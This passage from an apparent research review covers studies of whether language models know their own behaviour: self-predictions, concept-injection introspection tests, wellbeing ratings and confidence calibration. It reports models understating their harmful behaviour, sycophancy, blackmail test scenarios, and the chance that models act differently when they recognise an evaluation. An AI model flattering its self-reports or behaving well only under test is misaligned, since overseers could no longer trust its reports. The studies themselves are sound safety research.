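The self-predictions may still contain some information specific to the model. When the researchers removed what other models' behaviour predicted, self-predictions made with the exact test items had a correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) with the model's own behaviour. Most of this came from demographic bias and sycophancy, and the researchers had not planned the sycophancy analysis in advance. The remaining correlation could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the test items in a way that the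 other models' average behaviour doesn't capture.

Another result suggests how self-simulation could contribute. Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked whether another, named model would answer them correctly. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the processing that would answer it, whichever model the prediction is about.

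The findings for frontier models are less certain. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is possible. The researchers had predicted that they could rule out any meaningful advantage, which was one of the three predictions that failed.

Some of the safest models could not be scored on every test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took none of the harmful actions in the 24 blackmail and related scenarios, each run 20 times. A model that never does something and predicts that it never will is accurate, but correlation can't measure that accuracy because the model's behaviour doesn't vary. It is also unclear whether such models would behave as well outside a test, since the controls can't detect whether a model acted differently because it recognised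 the evaluation.

### A shift in the flattering direction

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general changed the rates they gave more clearly than it changed the accuracy of those rates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. With the exact test items, the gap was 9 points. For exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, models gave themselves higher rates than they gave AI agents in general.

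On sycophancy, the models' self-reports were 8 points below their measured rates, while their answers about AI agents in general were 5 points above those rates. Answers to "would you" questions often seem to be statements of policy, while answers about AI agents are more often estimates of frequency. In one comparison, 72% of individual answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents.

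The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On the test that awards points for wrong answers, direct self-reports were only 2 percentage points below the measured rate, whereas answers to the generic question about AI agents were 31 percentage points above it. Across all nine evaluations, the average error size was 25 percentage points for direct self-reports and 27 for the generic question. The generic question removes much of the understatement but leaves errors in both directions. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final test data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

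### Training on the model's own record

If ordinary training doesn't teach a model about its own habits, a developer could try to add training that does. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often the models had answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They tested whether each model could predict its acquiescence gap, which is how much more often it endorses a behaviour when the question is worded so that "yes" endorses it.

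Training raised the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predicted and actual gaps from 0.46 to 0.93 on kinds of question held out of training. But it also moved the actual gaps by about 27 points, so it changed the behaviour the model was being trained to predict. In Gemma 4 31B, the gaps moved by only 5 points.

After training changes a model's behaviour, the model may still describe its old behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B fits this pattern, because its predictions correlated more strongly with the training record (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). The researchers make the same claim about Llama, but the published figures show the opposite, with correlations of 0.74 for the record and 0.93 for the new behaviour. Either way, a tester has to measure the behaviour again after training.

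Fine-tuning can also raise scores by making a model behave more like other models. Llama's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.22, but during the same training the average of other models also came to predict its behaviour better, by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 could be new self-knowledge. None of the training sets produced gains across the evaluations as a whole.

The researchers also repeated the kind of training Binder and colleagues used. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation of its self-reports across evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Their hypothesis, which fits both sets of results, is that a model can learn to report an answer because it computes that answer while reading the prompt. On this account, no single computation contains a rate across many situations, so training can only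 store the rate as a separate fact.

### Predicting the effect of missing information

A model with only half of the relevant material should also be able to predict that the other half might change its answer, and warn the user. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested this with ten models that take both text and images.

In one task, a model received a film's plot summary without its poster and named the film's genres. It also said which genres it would name if it had the poster, and whether the summary alone was enough. The researchers then gave it both the summary and the poster and compared the answers. The other tasks were two kinds of mathematical problem, given as text or as an equivalent image, and driving questions with three of a car's six camera views.

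| Task | Predicted changes (median) | Actual changes (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Even or odd functions | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow in a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Each median covers ten models with one or the other input missing. The actual change was larger than the predicted change in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. Nothing changed in the other two.

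The wording of the question affected the size of the gap. The main prompt told models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. The researchers tried four other wordings on two of the models. The wording that left out this hint raised the median rate of predicted changes for films from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across the four wordings, actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 cases and fell below them in four.

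Part of the gap may come from asking the model for a specific new answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of keeping its list of genres, and no other list has more than a 10% chance. Its best single prediction is its present list, so a model that predicted as well as possible would forecast no change, even though a change is more likely than not.

The question about sufficiency avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to name the new answer, but it still gave poor warning of changes. For films, the median model called its information insufficient in 11.6% of cases and flagged only 13.9% of the answers that later changed. When it did give a warning, the answer changed 77.6% of the time, not much more than the rate of about 70% across all answers. Warnings on the driving questions were more informative, with a median precision of 100% and 58.6% of changes flagged, though there were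 only 55 questions.

Javadov and colleagues also checked whether asking for a self-report had caused the changes. When they used the same prompt format before and after restoring the missing input, the median for films was still 71.0% or 60.6%, depending on the format. They didn't need a generic-subject control to show that the predictions were wrong, because such a control prevents testers from crediting a model with self-knowledge when it predicts correctly for another reason.

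### Stated and revealed preferences

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement between what models state and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they asked five frontier models to choose the entity they preferred from every possible pair in a list of 72. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities should receive a donation. The rankings based on stated preferences and on donation advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

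The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Their performance on other tasks was much less related to their preferences. When told that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular entity, two of the five models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear relationship. On complex tasks with tools, preferences had no detectable effect.

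Slama and colleagues included several controls. They asked about preferences and behaviour in separate conversations, so the first answer couldn't prompt the second. The models could rank the entities alphabetically when told to, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so the preference rankings weren't arbitrary. For the reading questions, the researchers measured accuracy with no entity mentioned and with a prize for the user's own family.

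But Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies in this area lack a baseline prediction made without consulting the model. If all five models prefer the same entities, one model's stated preferences could predict another's advice just as well. The existing data would be enough to check this. The answer affects whether the rankings show self-knowledge. It matters less for the question Slama and colleagues asked, because a shared preference can still influence what each model does.

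The close match for donations is also easier to achieve than an accurate forecast of sycophancy. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" both require judging the same two entities, so a model can answer both from the same associations without predicting how it would act under pressure.

A model's preferences may be consistent across choices but still not motivate its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings to the choices of seven models. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, but the paper reports a gap between such preferences and behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences inferred from models' answers to direct questions with their choices in the last round of economic games, where planning ahead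 no longer matters. The two differed most consistently on the model's own monetary payoff. Differences on payoffs to a partner and effects on the environment depended on the game and the model.

Some mismatches may arise because the questions are too broad. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that earlier comparisons used broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviours weakly even in people. They contrast such traits with the intention to do one particular thing. Blandfort and Pawar's results also favour specific questions, since using the exact test items raised the correlation with behaviour from 0.04 to 0.24. But the same items raised it from 0.16 to 0.28 when the question was about AI agents in general, so a more specific question can improve a prediction without drawing on the model's knowledge of itself.

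## Checking reports about internal states and confidence

A tester can check a model's prediction of its own behavior by putting the model in that situation and watching what it does. Other self-descriptions, such as a statement that it is enjoying a conversation, are harder to check because the model's later behavior may neither confirm nor refute them. Researchers check these reports by comparing them with the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes.

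Researchers check these reports mainly with probes and steering, which can both use the same direction v in the model's activations. To find a direction for happiness, they can average the activations over happy texts and subtract the average over sad ones. A probe measures how far an activation vector h points in that direction (h · v), and steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A probe can show that a model's reports and its activations vary together, and steering can show whether the activations affect the reports.

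Steering can also produce a report that matches the model's activations even if the model has not detected anything about its own state. If researchers steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because steering has made that word likely.

### Concept injection

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) summarises an experiment designed to rule this out, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes it in full. The main test has four steps:

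1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector for each of 50 concepts.
2. In a new conversation, the prompt explained that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and do so only in some trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.
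3. In injection trials, software added the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. In control trials it added nothing.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A correct report had to affirm that there was an injected thought, name the concept, claim the detection before mentioning the concept, and be coherent.

The order matters because a steered model could start talking about the concept and then infer from its own words that something was wrong. In one reply that failed the test, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection.

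Claude Opus 4.1 gave correct reports in about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. None of the commercial Claude models claimed a detection in 100 control trials, though a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could easily produce that result. A missing report therefore means little. If half of all trials contain an injection, the lack of a correct report lowers the probability of one only from 50% to

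0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

Injections worked best in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4. Opus 4.1 usually failed to detect weaker injections. With much stronger ones, its response no longer addressed the question. For example, after an injection of "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model say yes, and found that they did not do so on unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also have claimed a detection because this let it talk about the concept, but the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

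These controls don't test whether the rest of a reply is accurate. Opus 4.1 described one thought as feeling "artificially placed", and the experiment cannot check that description. The model also noticed random vectors in 9 of 100 trials at a higher strength, and the concepts it named followed no pattern. In those trials, it may have detected a disturbance and made up the content.

In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model typically said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant to write it and invented a reason. The model's answer depended on earlier activations, as an introspective report should, but the second answer was false because Lindsey had inserted the word in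 that case too.

### Detections that a model doesn't report

A model can deny that a concept was injected into it even when its activations show signs that it detected the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied the injections by default, but when the researchers converted its middle-layer activations into word scores, much as the Jacobian lens does, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

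The document also made the reports more specific. The information that the reported concept gave about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so most of the information was still missing.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between detecting an injected concept vector and naming the concept, since a model can name the concept just by reading out the vector. According to Singh and colleagues, the study traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a distributed circuit that responds to anomalies. Adding one general-purpose vector raised detection reports for new concepts by about 75% while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. How readily a model reports an injection therefore seems partly separate from whether it detects one.

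Fine-tuning probably determines much of that readiness. In Lindsey's experiment, models trained only on their original text made so many false claims that none did better than chance. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals also made many false claims, although they had the same original training as the commercial versions.

### Training small models to locate an injection

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that the yes-or-no question doesn't show whether Llama 3.1 8B can detect an injected thought. Injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought, and by almost exactly the same amount when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. An appendix cites this correlation as evidence of genuine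 detection, but the main text draws the opposite conclusion, which the correlation supports.

They therefore showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector while it processed one of them, and asked which one. A general bias towards "yes" can't help with this. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* trains a model on examples of the task, with loss

L = −log p_θ(i | prompt)

where i is the number of the altered sentence. In a separate test, the researchers injected the vector into two sentences and asked which injection was stronger. The table gives average accuracy over many layers and strengths, after training with concept vectors at randomly chosen layers.

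| Model | Which sentence (chance 10%) | Which injection is stronger (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

Training clearly taught the smallest model to find the altered sentence. Hahami and colleagues also claim that the skill carried over to comparing strengths, because another version of the training raised the 1B model's accuracy on that task to 52.2%, but this is about what guessing would give. Accuracy reached 100% at the best combination of layer and strengths, so the other combinations together were no better than chance.

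The choice of layer also affects what the test measures. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) used the same task on untrained models and found accuracy of up to 88%, highest at early layers. An injection at the first layers alters the numbers that represent the words, so a model might find the altered sentence much as it would find one with a strange word in it.

### The case for surface cues

Singh and colleagues made this objection to concept injection in general. They added a condition that left the activations alone but used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. They argue that a model that can inspect its own activations should be able to distinguish this prompt from an injection.

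The researchers tested open models because outsiders can't inject vectors into Claude. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected injections with few false alarms, as Claude had. But both models also reported an injection when the researchers had altered only the text. When the researchers added a third answer for altered text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely reported anything in either version of the test.

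They also re-examined a biofeedback-like test by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). A classifier reads a model's activations on sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" and labels each one by its activations along a direction linked to wrongdoing. The model sees some sentences with their labels and predicts the labels of new ones. Ji-An and colleagues took success as a sign that the model monitors its activations, but a model could get the same score by judging whether the behaviour described is wrong.

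To remove that cue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting the classifier. The new labels still came from a direction in the activations but no longer matched any obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell close to that of always giving the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the main axes along which the activations varied. A classifier that saw only the numerical codes for the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted these labels about as well as the models did.

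Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for knowledge conflicts. They asked models to predict whether their activations favoured the answer learned in training, such as Paris, or a contradictory one in the prompt, such as Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of the learned answer, on a three-level scale, correctly 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only the codes for the subject and the contradictory answer was right 57% of the time.

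### What a defender can answer

The text-manipulation test weakens the claim that a model recognises an injection *as* a change to its activations, but it doesn't show that the model's reports are independent of its activations. In the original two-answer test, the prompt is identical in injection and control trials, so only the injection can explain a difference between the reports, as Singh and colleagues accept.

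A defender could also argue that the altered prompt is not a clean control. An instruction to be obsessed with dust presumably makes the model's activations represent dust more strongly. A model that then reports an unusual thought about dust may be describing its state correctly and mistaking only the cause. The cause still matters to an auditor, though, and such a report can't show whether someone has tampered with the model or just written an odd prompt.

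*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides evidence against the simplest surface cue as an explanation. Three models had to say which of ten positions had received an injected concept vector, and they did better than chance. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers put the concept words into the text instead, and it was below chance with random vectors of the same size. So neither the words nor the size of the disturbance alone explains the results, though adding one word to the text is much less odd than telling a model to be obsessed.

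A different objection applies to the shuffled labels. A model may fail to report an arbitrary direction because it plays no part in the model's computation and has no name, and a few examples may not be enough to teach it. People can report whether they are hungry but not the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons. Singh and colleagues also require that the text not reveal the labels. With fixed weights and no injection, the text determines every activation, so this requirement can only mean that no simple method recovers the labels from the text.

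The remaining disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes through an internal route rather than the model's own earlier words, and draws on an internal representation of being in that state. He offers only indirect evidence that models meet the last requirement. Singh and colleagues think behaviour alone can't show that they do. They point out that a model classifying film reviews also reads its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. In their view, researchers would have to find a separate process inside the model that monitors the one doing the task.

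### Ratings of wellbeing during a conversation

Injected concepts are artificial. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) instead examines states that arise in ordinary conversation. Llama 3.2 3B held 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday matters such as meal planning. At each turn, Martorell copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

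The model gave nearly the same digit every time. Martorell therefore used the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities:

rating = Σ i · P(i)

If the model gives 5 a probability of 60%, 6 a probability of 30% and 7 a probability of 10%, it will usually answer 5, but the weighted rating is 5.5. The weighted rating picks up small shifts that don't show in the written answer.

In the first version of the paper, these ratings correlated with probe readings taken from the model's previous reply, before the question, with rank correlations from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Steering the model along a probe's direction also moved the matching rating as expected. Martorell concluded that numeric self-reports could help track a model's internal states over a conversation.

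The latest version, retitled *Don't Ask*, reaches a less favourable conclusion. It covers eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 conversations per model, with probe readings taken before and after the question. The ratings follow the state after the question, not the state before it. To measure the effect of asking, Martorell compared the reading at the start of the answer with the reading at the start of the model's next reply when the conversation continued without the question. The question shifted the probed state and reduced how much it varied, in the median case to a fifth of the variation without the question.

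A happiness rating may therefore describe a state that the question helped to create. Steering still changes the ratings, so they depend on activations, but they are a poor record of how the conversation was going before the question. The two versions used different models, conversations, statistical adjustments and methods of building probes, so comparing them can't show which change reversed the result. Even after the question, the average correlation was 0.44 for wellbeing and 0.39 for interest, but only 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity.

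The probes also have limits. To build the wellbeing probe, Martorell told models to write in a sad or happy tone and compared their activations, so the probe may partly measure writing style. He also cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found that emotion probes follow the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's. A high wellbeing reading might therefore come from a cheerful user rather than from the model.

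### Reports of experience that change between runs

If a model's description of its experience reflects a definite state, the model should give much the same description each time it is asked the same question. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, tested this with a Gemini model at temperature 0.7. They asked each of 12 questions 30 times: four about the model's own experience, four philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists, and four with a checkable answer.

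A language model reduced each response to a short claim, and software converted the claims into vectors. Instability is one minus the average cosine similarity over all 435 pairs of claims, so identical claims score 0.

| Questions | Average instability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own experience | 0.343 | 0.295–0.384 |
| Philosophy | 0.192 | 0.181–0.197 |
| Checkable answer | 0.105 | 0.063–0.187 |

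The reports of experience varied most, even though the philosophical questions have no agreed answer either. Balani and Panda write that the three groups do not overlap, but a question about computer code scored 0.187 and one about free will scored 0.181.

The score is also a poor measure of meaning. The model answered that code question correctly all 30 times, so the variation must lie in how it explained the answer. "I have experiences" and "I have no experiences" mean opposite things, but they share most of their words and may receive similar vectors. The short claims already recorded whether the model affirmed or denied having experiences, so counting how often it switched would have been more direct.

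The model was also told to attend to its own processing before each question about experience, but not before the philosophical questions. Its reply to that prompt stayed in the context and probably differed from run to run, so some of the extra instability may come from the different contexts rather than from the questions. A fairer test would give the philosophical questions an opening turn too, or use the same first reply in every run. It would also need to go beyond the one model family and twelve questions used here.

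### Calibration

Stated confidence is easier to check than a report of experience, because it implies something testable about many answers. A model is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, 50% of the time when it states 50%, and so on. The usual summary of the errors is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where b is a group of answers with similar stated confidence, n_b is its size and N is the total. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 answers and gets 70 right, and states 50% for another 100 and gets 55 right. The errors are 20 and 5 points, so the ECE is 12.5 points.

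Well-calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. This model is right 62.5% of the time, so if it stated 62.5% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a reader couldn't tell which answers to trust. A test should also measure whether the model states higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

Martorell reviews research showing that models' stated confidence clusters in a narrow, high range and agrees only weakly to moderately with the probabilities they assign to their answers. But stated confidence seems less artificial than the happiness ratings. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that a model forms the basis of its stated confidence while generating the answer and stores it until someone asks for it. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that asking for confidence alongside a multiple-choice question barely changes the probabilities of the answers.

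### Whether models act on their confidence

Suppose the model in the example can pass questions to a teammate who is right 60% of the time. If it acts on its stated confidence, it answers the 90% group itself and gives the 50% group to the teammate. Together they get 65% right, compared with 62.5% for the model alone, so even poorly calibrated confidence can help. If the teammate is right 80% of the time, overconfidence does harm, because the model still answers the 90% group, which it gets right only 70% of the time, instead of passing it on.

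*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a game of this kind, played by eleven models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded. The models first answered every question alone. They then saw examples of a teammate's results and chose, for each question, whether to answer it or delegate it to the teammate. Eight of the eleven raised their accuracy by more than chance on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions.

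Some of the failures came from a poor threshold for delegating rather than a lack of any signal. For example, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often. Most models showed some ability on every set of questions, measured by the correlation between a model's choice to answer or delegate and whether it had answered correctly alone, but the highest correlation was 0.32. Part of this correlation may come from visible cues such as question length.

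Models never state their confidence in the game, so the results show whether they act on some signal of what they know, but not whether they act on the confidence they would report. Researchers could test this by asking for the model's confidence in a separate conversation and checking whether the model delegates whenever that confidence is below the teammate's accuracy. If a model reports 90% confidence but still passes the question to a teammate whose accuracy is lower than that, it is not acting on its report.

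### How wording and fine-tuning change confidence

Question format changed how models behaved in the delegation game. When the researchers removed the answer options from the science questions, models became more overconfident and most gained much less from delegating. When they added options to the factual questions, several models that had failed succeeded. Listed options let a model recognise the right answer, but they also make a guess more likely to be correct, so the two formats may require different thresholds.

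The evidence on fine-tuning is less direct. GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o at delegating, and Claude models did better than their general ability would suggest. The researchers attribute such differences partly to post-training, but the models also differ in many other ways. The earlier experiment that trained PaLM 2-S to answer "I don't know" is closer to a controlled test. The training changed which questions the model answered, but the researchers did not ask it to state its confidence.

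Fine-tuning can also worsen calibration by lowering a model's accuracy while its stated confidence stays the same. PaLM 2-S's accuracy on its best-known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. If a model's accuracy fell that much while it kept stating 95% confidence, its calibration error on those questions would grow from less than one percentage point to about 39.

A developer can check for this by asking the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and recording both its accuracy and its stated confidence. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the accuracy of answers given with 90% confidence requires about 350 such answers per version, according to the formula used earlier for changes in how often a source is cited.
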